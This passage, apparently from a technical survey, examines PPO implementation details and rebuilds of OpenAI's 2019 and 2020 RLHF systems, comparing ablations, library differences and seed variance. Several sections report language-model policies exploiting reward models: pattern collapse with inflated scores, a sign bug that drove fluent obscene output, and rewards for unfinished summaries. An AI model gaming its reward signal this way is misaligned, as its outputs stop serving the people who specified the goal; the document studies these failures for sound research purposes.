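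An ε of 0.2 means a 20% change when it limits a probability ratio, but here it means 0.2 points of return. On a task with returns in the thousands, that would slow the value network to a crawl. The effect of value clipping therefore depends on reward scaling, which brings returns down to a modest size. The code keeps a running discounted sum of the rewards so far and divides each new reward by the standard deviation of that sum:

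$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad \tilde{r}_t = \frac{r_t}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_t)}$$

r is the raw reward and γ is the discount factor, usually 0.99. Dividing by a standard deviation of 50 turns a reward of 5 into 0.1. The code does not subtract the mean, so positive rewards stay positive. The standard deviation changes as the policy improves, so the same raw reward can be scaled to a smaller value late in training than early on.

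None of the nine code details is specific to PPO. A programmer could add most of them to any policy-gradient algorithm, but the TRPO implementations that researchers compared with PPO lacked them.

Engstrom and colleagues tested the first four code details in the table. They trained PPO on Walker2d and a simulated human figure called Humanoid with all 16 combinations of the four switched on or off. For each combination, they tried a range of learning rates with five seeds and kept the learning rate with the best average. Reward scaling, annealing and the initialisation scheme each made a clear difference, and the best scores needed all three. Value clipping had no clear benefit. The team did not have enough computing power to test the other five this way.

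### The two-by-two experiment

The main experiment tested each kind of update step with and without the package of optimisations. PPO-M, for "minimal", is PPO without the package, and TRPO+ is TRPO with a version of it. The table gives average returns over at least 80 runs each, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (with optimisations) | 3,292 (3,157 to 3,426) | 2,513 (2,391 to 2,632) | 806 (785 to 827) |
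| PPO-M (without) | 2,735 (2,602 to 2,866) | 2,142 (2,008 to 2,279) | 674 (656 to 695) |
| TRPO+ (with optimisations) | 3,050 (2,976 to 3,126) | 2,466 (2,381 to 2,549) | 1,030 (979 to 1,083) |
| TRPO (without) | 2,791 (2,709 to 2,873) | 2,043 (1,948 to 2,136) | 586 (576 to 596) |

The usual comparison is between the first and last rows, where PPO scores higher on all three tasks. With the package held equal, most of its lead disappears. On Hopper, PPO is 470 points ahead of plain TRPO but only 47 ahead of TRPO+, and on Humanoid it is 224 points behind TRPO+.

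Engstrom and colleagues sum up the table with two measures:

$$\mathrm{AAI} = \max\{|\text{PPO} - \text{TRPO+}|,\ |\text{PPO-M} - \text{TRPO}|\}$$

$$\mathrm{ACLI} = \max\{|\text{PPO} - \text{PPO-M}|,\ |\text{TRPO+} - \text{TRPO}|\}$$

AAI is the larger effect of changing the algorithm, and ACLI is the larger effect of adding the optimisations. On Hopper, changing the algorithm makes a difference of 47 with the package and 99 without it, so AAI is 99. Adding the package raises PPO by 371 and TRPO by 423, so ACLI is 423. (The paper prints 421.)

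The A in both names stands for "average", but the formulas use the maximum of the absolute differences. The contrast is sharper if the differences are averaged with their signs kept, so that a positive algorithm effect means PPO is better.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm effect (AAI) | 242 | 99 | 224 |
| Code effect (ACLI) | 557 | 423 | 444 |
| Average algorithm effect, with sign | +93 | +73 | −68 |
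| Average code effect, with sign | +408 | +397 | +288 |

The code's share of PPO's lead over TRPO is harder to determine, because it depends on which change comes first. On Walker2d, PPO scores 501 points more than TRPO. Switching from TRPO's step to PPO's first lowers the score by 56 points, and adding the optimisations then raises it by 557, which is more than the whole lead. Adding the optimisations first raises the score by 259 points, about half the lead, and switching to PPO's step then adds 242. On Hopper, the code's share is 79% or 90%, depending on the order. The paper's claim that code-level optimisations explain most of PPO's gain over TRPO holds in either order, though only narrowly on Walker2d when the optimisations come first.

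Engstrom and colleagues overstate their result, however, when they write that the choice of algorithm had no significant effect on any task once the optimisations were fixed. On Humanoid, the intervals for PPO and TRPO+ are far apart, as are those for PPO-M and TRPO. PPO also beats TRPO+ on Walker2d, by a narrower margin. On Hopper the difference could be zero, but judging by the widths of the intervals, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of more than about 200 points. So the update step matters on some tasks, although neither step is better in general.

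### How equal the code really was

For PPO, the team took the optimisations from OpenAI's code and searched only over a few other settings, such as the learning rates and the clipping range. For TRPO+, they also searched over the optimisations. They added a tenth optimisation, a schedule that changes the KL limit during training, as a counterpart to PPO's learning-rate annealing. The search therefore had more chances to find a good configuration for TRPO+, so the TRPO+ scores may overstate how much PPO's particular set of optimisations improves TRPO.

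The settings listed in the appendix also differ in other ways. On Humanoid, TRPO+ used 0.85 for λ, the advantage estimator's parameter for how much weight later rewards receive, while the other three versions used 0.95. This could account for some of TRPO+'s 224-point lead over PPO. The maximum gradient length for PPO is listed as −1 on every task, as it is for the two versions without optimisations. A negative maximum only makes sense as a code for "off", so the PPO runs apparently lacked a limit on gradient length, one of the nine optimisations, while the TRPO+ runs had it.

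These differences weaken the TRPO comparison more than the PPO comparison. Comparing PPO with PPO-M is simpler, and the loss of 132 to 557 points comes from removing code that the PPO paper hardly discusses. A weak reimplementation is unlikely to explain the loss, because the team's PPO performed much like OpenAI's, which had scored 3,424 on Walker2d and 2,316 on Hopper. All three tasks are simulated walking or hopping, so the experiment provides no evidence about video games or language models.

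### PPO without its clipping

The team also trained PPO with the clipping range set to 10³², which switches clipping off. For this version, called PPO-NoClip, the team again used a search to choose which code-level optimisations to keep.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO-NoClip | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| PPO-M | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |

On all three tasks, PPO with the code optimisations but no clipping scored higher than PPO with clipping but no optimisations, although the two intervals overlap on Walker2d. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that PPO does not need clipping to perform well. Clipping may still help on Walker2d, where standard PPO scored 425 points higher than the optimised version without clipping.

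In the 2017 tests, however, PPO's objective without clipping did worse than a random policy. The learning rate probably explains much of the difference. Schulman and colleagues varied only the clipping and penalty settings, so their unclipped version used the same learning rate as the clipped one. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the learning rate, and the best values for PPO-NoClip were 5 to 7.5 times lower than for PPO. Smaller steps also keep the new policy close to the old one. A very bad result on HalfCheetah, which the later experiment didn't include, made the 2017 average so low. Together, the results suggest that removing clipping can ruin training if nothing else changes, but that careful tuning can largely replace clipping.

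Clipping also fails to keep the probability ratio within its bounds. Engstrom and colleagues trained agents on Humanoid and recorded the largest ratio in the batch after every 25th update. It was consistently above the upper bound of 1 + ε for both PPO and PPO-M. This is a strict test, since a single action out of about 2,000 in the batch is enough to fail it. The average KL divergence between successive policies, however, stayed below 0.07, the limit for TRPO on that task. So PPO keeps its updates small on average, but not by holding every ratio within the bounds, as its formula suggests.

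The optimisations also changed how far the policy moved in each update. The KL divergence per update rose throughout training for PPO-M, but for full PPO it peaked halfway through and then fell. Learning-rate annealing could explain the fall, because a shrinking learning rate makes every update smaller, although the team did not test this separately. TRPO and PPO are both supposed to control the distance between successive policies, but in these experiments that distance depended on parts of the code that neither algorithm's description covers.

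### A search over 50 choices

Testing every combination of four on-off choices took 16 configurations, but 50 such choices would require about 10¹⁵. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues at Google therefore sampled combinations at random in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). They wrote one program with options for more than 50 choices and used it to train over 250,000 policies on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Humanoid and Ant. They first checked that the program matched the published PPO scores when every option was set as in OpenAI's code.

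The team sorted the choices into eight groups whose members were likely to interact, such as the network architecture settings. They sampled at random within one group and left the other options close to OpenAI's defaults. The learning rate was in every group because it interacts with so many other settings. Sampling all the options at once did not work because almost every configuration contained at least one setting that prevented learning. Changing one option at a time would have been misleading because the best value of one often depends on another.

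To judge each value of a choice, they took the 95th percentile of the scores of all sampled configurations that shared it. This is roughly the best result that a researcher could expect after fixing that value and trying 20 random settings for the rest of the group. A value therefore does not look bad merely because it was often paired with an unsuitable learning rate. Each configuration's score was the median of three seeds, averaged over all of training, which favours policies that learn quickly.

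Eight of Engstrom and colleagues' nine optimisations have a counterpart in this study. Neither team isolated reward clipping.

| Optimisation | Engstrom and colleagues | Andrychowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Value clipping | No clear benefit | Hurts at every threshold |
| Reward scaling | Needed for the best scores | Tested a relative, normalising the value function: crucial on two tasks, harmful on Walker2d |
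| Initialisation | Needed for the best scores | Scale of the policy's last layer matters greatly, the rest little |
| Learning-rate annealing | Needed for the best scores | Small gains on four of five tasks, 15% on Ant |
| Observation normalisation | Not tested separately | Crucial on every task except Hopper |
| Observation clipping | Not tested separately | Little evidence of benefit |
| Tanh activations | Not tested separately | Best of the activation functions tried |
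| Global gradient clipping | Not tested separately | Small benefit |

The most surprising result was that making the initial weights of the policy's last layer 100 times smaller raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. With such small weights, the policy starts with nearly the same distribution of actions in every state, centred on zero force. Papers rarely mention this setting or the starting width of the distribution, which also mattered. A starting standard deviation of 0.5 was best on every task except Hopper.

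Some undocumented details didn't matter. OpenAI's code sets an unusual value for Adam's epsilon, but Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the values they tried made no difference. Handling time limits correctly made no difference either, probably because the limit on these tasks was long, at 1,000 steps. Correct handling could matter more on tasks with short limits.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also compared PPO's loss with several alternatives, though not with TRPO. PPO was best on four tasks and among the best on HalfCheetah. Two losses that do nothing to keep the new policy near the old one did worst, and the team concluded that keeping the two close is crucial for learning efficiently from limited data. This does not necessarily contradict the good results of PPO-NoClip, because the two poor losses are not the same as PPO's objective without clipping, and PPO-NoClip relied on a low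 learning rate, which a score that rewards fast learning would penalise. The team also kept the settings outside each group close to PPO's defaults, which may have favoured PPO's loss. They caution against reading the comparison as a general ranking.

The study was also limited to finding interactions within a group. If value clipping works well only with a certain reward scale, as its formula suggests it might, an experiment that varies one and fixes the other would not reveal that dependence.

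### A checklist for rebuilding PPO

The ICLR Blog Track guide lists 37 details of OpenAI's code, whether or not they improve the scores. Of these, 13 apply to every task, 9 to Atari games, 9 to robots, 5 to networks with memory, and 1 to games where a player presses several buttons at once.

One of the general details is advantage normalisation. Before each gradient step, the code subtracts the mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation, using separate values for each minibatch, the small portion of the data used for one step. An advantage of 3 becomes +1 in a minibatch with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, but −0.5 in a minibatch with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation. The same action can therefore become more or less likely depending on which other actions share its minibatch. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that advantage normalisation hardly affected the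 scores on robot tasks.

For Atari, the code replaces every reward with its sign, so hitting a 200-point target and hitting a 10-point target both count as +1. This keeps rewards on a similar scale across games, but the policy then trains on a different objective from the one researchers report. The code also treats the loss of a life as the end of an episode during training. The guide cites earlier work that advises against this, but keeps the practice to match the original.

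Another Atari detail is pressing the fire button at the start of games that stay frozen until the player fires. The guide reports finding no source for it in the literature, and according to anecdotal conversations, nobody at OpenAI or DeepMind knew where it came from. Dividing pixel values by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1 seems trivial but proved important, because without it the first update changed the policy enormously.

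In the guide's survey of published scores, libraries that copied the details of OpenAI's final version had fairly similar results, while the others varied more. This suggests that copying the details makes results more consistent, but the comparison is rough because the libraries trained for different numbers of steps and some reported only one seed.

### Testing whether PPO programs are interchangeable

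Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, found 23 papers published between 2017 and 2024 that treated different implementations of the same algorithm as equivalent. To test this assumption, they gave five PPO implementations (OpenAI Baselines, Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou) the same hyperparameters and trained each one five times on each of 56 Atari games.

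Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL beat a professional human tester in half of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15%. This gap is weaker evidence about PPO than it appears, because Tianshou's developers traced their library's poor scores to a misleading code example in its repository. Tianshou's scores seem to count each reward as one point, whatever its size. It matched the best programs on Pong (20.8 against 20.9 for Stable Baselines3), Freeway (33.0 against 33.1) and Enduro (940 against 882), where points come one at a time. On Space Invaders, where each target is worth many points, it scored 26 against 1,138. On Bowling, which has ten rounds, it scored exactly 10.0.

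One would expect this pattern if the program had recorded the sign of each reward instead of the points. In that case, Tianshou's policies may have played about as well as the others, and the error was in the measurement. Hundal and colleagues instead attribute Tianshou's successes to the simplicity of games like Pong. But Tianshou's developers had reported a score of about 400 on Breakout, in line with the best libraries, whereas the 2025 test gave 20.

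RLlib's failure looks more genuine. It lost almost every point on Pong and scored 0 on Enduro. Its developers had not responded to the report before publication, and Hundal and colleagues accept that they may have misconfigured it. The low scores of both libraries still show that people who download a standard program and follow its examples, as the team did, can get poor results.

The three good programs performed about equally well overall, but a one-way analysis of variance, which extends the t-test to more than two groups, found significant differences between them in nine of the 56 games. One cause was that Baselines used an older version of the Atari software that let episodes run for more than 108,000 frames, while the other two programs stopped at 108,000. On Atlantis, Baselines averaged 2,088,141 points, more than twice the score of either of the others. With the same limit, it scored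 848,218, slightly below both. This correction removed the significant differences in three of the nine games. Making the programs treat gradients the same way did not remove any.

With 56 tests at the 5% level, about three games would show a significant difference by chance even if the programs were identical. At a threshold strict enough to allow for this, 0.05/56 or about 0.0009, four of the original nine games still differ significantly before the correction, and only Chopper Command does after it. In that game, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL scored between 5,500 and 6,100, while Baselines scored about 900. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL developers later found two more differences, in the handling of timeouts and in value clipping, that might explain the remaining gap. The three programs can fairly be assumed interchangeable on average over many games, but not safely on any particular game.

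Hundal and colleagues also tested whether switching implementations can change a study's conclusions. They repeated three of Islam and colleagues' experiments with DDPG on HalfCheetah, using the Stable Baselines3 version and five runs per setting. A batch size of 128 was again better than 64 or 32. The original study had also found a clear advantage for the largest of three networks and for unscaled rewards, but in the repetition the largest network did no better than the middle one, and reward scale made no clear difference. Hundal and colleagues count these as two flipped outcomes out of three. In both cases, though, an advantage failed to reappear and no ranking reversed, and five runs per setting could easily miss a real advantage of moderate size.

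## Rebuilding OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 RLHF systems from the code

OpenAI's 2019 RLHF system took its PPO code from Baselines, the library whose undocumented details had greatly affected results on simulated robots. Training a language model added further details, such as how to handle the end-of-text marker and a reward that comes from a second network. Ziegler and colleagues released part of the system's code with their paper. In October 2023, Huang and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains software for training them, published an attempt to reproduce the system's results with new code.

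### The 2019 system, four years later

The system's policy, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, took an excerpt from a book and generated 24 more tokens. Labellers chose the best of four continuations, picking the most positive in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. Ziegler and colleagues trained models with about 5,000 of these choices. Labellers preferred the trained models' continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description.

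By 2023 the original program was hard to run. Part of OpenAI's text data was corrupted or lost, so Huang and colleagues substituted similar datasets, which may have changed the results. The program also used an early version of TensorFlow that did not work on A100 graphics processors. A single older V100 ran out of memory because the code split each large batch across eight processors and could not process it in smaller portions. Eight V100s with 16 gigabytes each also ran out of memory. The only setup that worked was eight V100s with 32 gigabytes each, which the team could rent only from Amazon, at about $31 an hour.

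On the sentiment and description tasks, the new program's learning curves were nearly identical to the original's. This is good evidence that the two programs train the same way on these tasks, although the team did not repeat the human evaluations.

They did not reproduce the 2019 summarisation results. One run took almost four days, or just under $3,000 at Amazon's price. The reward rose, but the summaries did not show what Ziegler and colleagues had called "smart copying", in which the policy copied whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant openings. The lost data, a bug or an unlucky seed could explain the failure. Ziegler and colleagues had warned of considerable variation between training runs. In their evaluation of Reddit summaries, a policy trained with 60,000 human labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which they attributed to noise.

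In the 2023 post, Huang and colleagues also describe a suspected seeding bug in OpenAI's code. The program ran eight parallel processes, each seeded with the main seed plus 100,003 times the process number, so that they would sample different continuations. But it apparently shuffled the dataset with the same seed in every process. If the code did not divide the data among the processes, all eight would have drawn the same prompts in the same order, and a batch of 1,024 continuations would have covered only 128 different prompts. Huang and colleagues do not report testing this.

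### Two versions of Adam

To find out why their early updates differed from OpenAI's, the team recorded the prompts, continuations and rewards from the original program and fed them to the new one. With the data held equal, the remaining difference came from Adam, the optimiser. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so weights with small and large gradients move at similar speeds. A small constant, epsilon, keeps the denominator away from zero. Both averages start at zero, so Adam also corrects them for being too small at first. PyTorch adds epsilon after this correction and TensorFlow adds it before. Written in the same form, the changes to a weight are

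$$\text{PyTorch: } -\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{TensorFlow: } -\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

Here α is the learning rate, m̂ and v̂ are the corrected averages, t counts the updates, and β₂ sets how slowly the average of squared gradients changes. With the usual β₂ of 0.999, TensorFlow's epsilon is effectively 32 times as large as PyTorch's on the first update, 3.2 times on the hundredth and 1.3 times on the thousandth.

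Suppose epsilon is 0.00001 and a weight's first gradient is 0.0001. PyTorch moves the weight by 0.91 times the learning rate, and TensorFlow moves it by 0.24 times the learning rate. If the gradient is 0.01 instead, the multiples are 1.00 and 0.97. The choice of library therefore matters early in training, and for weights with small gradients.

The measurements after two epochs on the recorded data show the difference.

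| | OpenAI's original | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence from the starting policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of probability ratios clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's version of Adam, the policy moved about six times as far as in the original, measured by KL divergence. When the team rewrote Adam in TensorFlow's style, the numbers almost matched.

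For a small GPT-2 model, the two versions of Adam led to similar final performance. With GPT-2 XL, the largest model in that family, PyTorch's version caused spikes in the KL divergence, which reached 17.5 with one seed although the target was 6. Huang and colleagues do not explain why the larger model was more affected. Its individual weights may have smaller gradients, and epsilon matters most when gradients are small. The effect of epsilon also depends on the setting, since Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that its value made no difference on robot tasks.

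A smaller mismatch between the libraries affects reward whitening, which divides the rewards in a minibatch by their standard deviation. When calculating the variance of n numbers, TensorFlow divides by n, while PyTorch defaults to n − 1. For nine rewards from 1.2 to 2.0, the variance is 0.067 in TensorFlow and 0.075 in PyTorch. With hundreds of rewards, the difference is negligible.

### The 2020 summarisation system

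In 2024, a larger team led by Huang rebuilt OpenAI's next system, which summarises Reddit posts. They wrote the whole pipeline from scratch and used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they repeated all three training stages with four seeds, and they used a learning rate of 0.000003 throughout. Their paper lists 25 implementation details.

As the judge, GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. That comparison shows the pipeline works, but it does not establish that the new program matches the old one, because the new models are larger and started from different pretraining. Length also complicates the win rates, because PPO made the summaries longer and longer summaries won more often. The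 PPO models still beat the fine-tuned ones when the team compared summaries of similar length.

The smallest models varied most, and two of their four seeds gave the collapsed runs described at the start of the report. The reward models may partly explain this. When the team gave GPT-3.5 and the reward models the same pairs of summaries, the 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, which is below chance. The larger ones agreed 73% and 77% of the time. A policy that maximised the small reward model's score could therefore do badly when GPT-3.5 judged its summaries. But this cannot fully explain the collapses, since the other two seeds did not collapse.

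The reward models' results appear to vary more or less between seeds depending on the measurement. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the four seeds.

| Reward model | Accuracy on Reddit summaries | Accuracy on news summaries | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% ± 0.2 | 62.7% ± 1.3 | 2.1 ± 0.9 |
| 2.8B | 66.9% ± 0.3 | 66.5% ± 1.0 | 0.9 ± 2.4 |
| 6.9B | 68.9% ± 0.4 | 68.6% ± 0.3 | 4.8 ± 1.5 |

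Results hardly differ between seeds on Reddit posts, but on news articles, which the reward models never saw in training, the spread is several times larger for the two smaller sizes. Part of that may be noise from a smaller test set. The average score varies widely because the training loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 3 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. To correct for this, OpenAI shifted the scores after training so that human-written summaries average zero, and the rebuild does the same.

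### Details that text generation adds

Dropout keeps PPO's probability ratio from starting at exactly 1. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.30 on the sampling pass and 0.23 on the next, because dropout has switched off different units. The ratio is 0.77, below the usual lower bound of 0.8. If the token's advantage is negative, clipping removes the token from the update even though the weights have not changed. Dropout also distorts the KL penalty, because it makes the policy and the reference model appear to disagree at the start of training, when they are identical. Both rebuilds therefore turn dropout off. Using different software for sampling and training can similarly shift the ratio.

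Training programs process several texts at once and fill the shorter ones with a padding token so that all have the same length. They leave the padding out of the loss so the model doesn't learn to write it. GPT-2 has no padding token, so programmers often reuse its end-of-text token. The program then leaves the real end of every summary out of the loss too, and the model never learns when to stop. Huang and colleagues use a separate padding token, and their final models end their summaries properly.

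The end of the summary also determines the reward. A reward model produces a number at every token, but its training loss uses only the one at the end, so only that one is meaningful. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the values start at −4.87 and −4.47, reach 0.24 at the final question mark, and are 0.65 at the end token. To find the 0.65, the code looks for the first padding token and steps back one place. If the end token doubled as padding, this rule would stop one place too early and return 0.24. According to the 2023 post, OpenAI's 2020 code reads the value just before the end token, but according to the 2024 paper, it reads the value at the end token.

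A summary without an end token has no valid score, so the 2024 program gives it −1. The team inferred this rule from the 2019 system, which gave −1 to continuations without a full stop in the right place. The penalty discourages summaries that never end only if ordinary summaries score above −1, which is one reason the zero point of the reward scale matters. In two examples in the paper, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gives the fine-tuned model's summaries −3.4 and −4.0. A policy whose summaries started with such scores could get a higher reward by not ending them, at least until it learned to write better ones.

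Sampling temperature can also create a mismatch between sampling and training. A language model gives every possible token a raw score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Programs often divide the logits by a temperature first, here 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the more likely one has a probability of 0.73 without the division and 0.81 with it. A program that divides by 0.7 during sampling but not during training calculates updates for a policy that did not produce the data. When both steps use the division and every sampled token has the same advantage, the updates to the logits cancel out on average. With the mismatch, the more likely token appears in 81% of samples but the update formula uses a probability of 73%, so the token's logit drifts even if neither token is better. In an informal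 test for the 2023 post, leaving out the division made the KL divergence rise faster than expected and performance worsen.

The last detail is the distribution of the reward model's starting weights, which OpenAI's 2020 paper gives as N(0, 1/(d + 1)), where d is the width of the network. Huang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1) in the code and call the missing square root a typo. However, the second number in this notation often stands for the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and in that case the paper and the code agree. A reader with only the paper could not have known which was meant, and could have started with weights 36 times too small. For a network 1,280 units wide, such as the 2019 policy, the standard deviation would have been 0.0008 instead of 0.028. With inputs of ordinary size, the starting scores would then have had a spread of about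 0.03 instead of about 1.

### What the teams tested and what they only listed

An ablation tests a detail by repeating the training without it. Most of the details on the two lists did not go through one.

| Detail | Evidence in the two rebuilds |
|---|---|
| Reward whitening | Ablated: it lowered the win rate and shortened the summaries, but made little difference at equal length |
| PyTorch or TensorFlow version of Adam | Compared on two sizes of GPT-2 |
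| Dividing logits by the temperature | Informal test |
| Padding on the left or the right | Measured: the average score differs by 0.0005 for the largest reward model |
| No dropout, separate padding token, score at the end token, starting weights of the reward model | Reasons given, no ablation |

The 2024 paper ablates only one detail of the PPO stage, reward whitening, which it marks as optional. It also compares reward models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The DPO models were less accurate than the reward models on held-out comparisons at all three sizes and with all four seeds, so this finding does not depend on a single seed.

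The reasons for the untested details are mostly convincing. For example, a model can't learn to produce an end token if its loss never includes one, and this doesn't need an experiment to confirm. The reasoning about the starting weights is less convincing, because training might correct a bad start within a few hundred steps. The lists are most useful to someone who wants to match OpenAI's results, and so has good reason to copy everything, but they are less helpful for deciding which details to check first when training fails.

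### The sign error of 2019

During the work on the 2019 system, Ziegler and colleagues reorganised some code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They write that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The reward formula shows why the combination was worse than either a working program or a plainly broken one. The intended reward is

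$$R = r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

where r is the reward model's score, π the policy's probability for a continuation and ρ the original model's. Reversing the whole reward gives

$$-R = -r + \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

The penalty has become a bonus. The policy now earns more for text that the original model considers unlikely, and almost any random string of tokens is less likely than a sentence. Reversing the sign of the KL term as well gives

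$$-r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

The penalty is back, so the policy has to stay close to natural language, but it seeks the lowest scores instead of the highest.

In an invented example, β is 0.15 and each of three policies always writes a fixed sequence of 24 tokens. Suppose the original model gives ordinary text a log-probability of −60. For tokens drawn uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, the log-probability is about −260. The log ratios are then 60 and 260.

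| Continuation | Score r | Intended reward | Whole reward reversed | KL sign reversed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 2 | −7 | 7 | −11 |
| Fluent but obscene sentence | −3 | −12 | 12 | −6 |
| Random tokens | 0 | −39 | 39 | −39 |

The cheerful sentence earns the most under the intended reward, random tokens when the whole reward is reversed, and the obscene sentence after both reversals.

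This is close to what happened. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful, so the reward model gave it very low scores. The policy quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after it had finished. They suggest that any labeller should be able to stop a training run, just as workers on Toyota's assembly lines can halt production by pulling a cord.

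Someone had to read the output to catch the error. More seeds would not have helped, because every run would have optimized the same reversed goal, and a check for garbled text would have missed it because the output was fluent. Sign errors are also easy to make in a written description. The 2023 post defines the KL term as β times the log ratio and adds it to the score, with no minus sign. Taken literally, this rewards drifting away from the original model. The mistake is presumably only in the text, since the program matched OpenAI's learning curves.

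### Training curves that hid a failure

Zheng, Dou and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance found in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) that a run can fail without any bug while its main curves look normal. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model to be helpful and harmless. With a plain version of PPO, the training loss settled and the reward kept rising, but people and GPT-4 did not find the answers correspondingly better. The policy had learned patterns that earned unusually high scores from the reward model, a failure the team calls pattern collapse.

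The collapsed policy wrote longer answers, and its KL divergence from the starting model grew. Its perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, fell because the policy had settled into a few fixed patterns. Zheng and colleagues recommend monitoring these three measurements instead of relying on reward and loss. Huang and colleagues' failed runs are consistent with this advice, since their reward was higher than that of the other seeds and only the KL divergence indicated a problem.

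Reward model accuracy was also an unreliable guide to PPO's results. After 200 training steps, the reward model was about as accurate as after a full pass through the data, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results with the 200-step version. This may help explain why reward models with nearly identical accuracy led to both sound and collapsed policies in the summarisation rebuild.

The team then tried the standard PPO details one at a time. Reward scaling, which Engstrom and colleagues had found necessary for the best scores on robots, made no clear difference. Normalising and clipping the reward worked better. The code subtracts the average reward, divides by the standard deviation σ and cuts off the result at a limit δ:

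$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right)$$

With δ at 0.3, an answer that scores four standard deviations above average counts for no more than one that scores 0.3 above, so the policy gains nothing extra from an exploit with an extreme score. Even this setting only delayed the problem, because the warning signs kept rising slowly.

The KL penalty on each token mattered most. With a coefficient of 0.05, training remained stable for much longer. Anthropic had earlier used 0.001 and seen no significant effect, so the difference in coefficients may explain the disagreement. But a coefficient of 0.05 does not guarantee stability, since Huang and colleagues also used it and two of their runs collapsed. The effect of a given coefficient depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between reward models.

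| Detail | Effect in Zheng and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|
| Normalising and clipping advantages | Similar to clipping rewards, but harder to tune |
| Bonus for varied output (entropy bonus) | Very sensitive to settings, no clear advantage over the KL penalty |
| Starting the value network from the reward model or the fine-tuned model | Similar results in the end |
| Training the value network before PPO begins | More stable early training |
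| Skipping supervised fine-tuning | Severe loss of language ability |

Huang and colleagues start the value network from the reward model, as OpenAI did, to improve the early updates, but they report no ablation of this choice. Zheng and colleagues' value-network result suggests that the starting point matters less than giving the network some training before updating the policy.

PPO-max combines the helpful details into one recipe. It normalises and clips rewards, applies the KL penalty, trains the value network in advance, and replaces samples after using them briefly. It also limits gradient size, clips the value loss and mixes in some ordinary pretraining to preserve language skills. PPO-max ran stably for 10,000 steps. On English prompts designed to test harmlessness, human raters preferred the PPO-max model's answer 62% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 5%, with ties making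 up the rest. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%.

These experiments identify plausible causes of instability, but the main text doesn't show how much results varied between seeds in the comparisons of individual details, so a setting could have looked stable because of the seed used. The team also says it prioritized stability over the best final performance.

### What open RLHF code does now

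Hugging Face has built one of these safeguards into TRL, its open library for training language models. The library's documentation page *PPO Trainer* recommends the "EOS trick", a penalty for answers without an end token. TRL subtracts a fixed amount from the score, whereas the 2024 rebuild replaces the score with −1. With a penalty of 1, an unfinished answer that the reward model scores at 3 receives 2 in TRL and −1 in the rebuild. If the score is −4, TRL gives −5 and the rebuild gives −1. Subtraction avoids rewarding a low-scoring policy for not finishing, but it leaves a high-scoring unfinished answer with most of its reward.

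Hugging Face's example command uses the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and a learning rate of 0.000003, as the 2024 rebuild did. However, it makes one pass over each batch of samples instead of the rebuild's four, and it uses a dummy reward model. It is meant to check that the software runs, and anyone who copies it for real training would not be using the configuration that produced the published results.

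PPO is no longer the main method in Hugging Face's *TRL* library. The library's August 2026 list of training methods labels PPO "experimental", but not GRPO or RLOO, neither of which uses a value network. Memory use is one likely reason. PPO needs a policy, a value network, a reward model and a reference model, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the memory requirement at close to four times that of the policy alone.

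Another open training library, verl, lets users set details that programmers once hard-coded. Its documentation page, *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, lists settings for how many passes to make over each batch and how to estimate advantages. Users can also subtract the KL penalty from the reward, as OpenAI did, or add it to the loss. A penalty in the reward passes through the advantage estimate, so whitening and clipping affect it, while a penalty in the loss acts on the weights directly. Two teams could therefore both report "PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05" but train in different ways.

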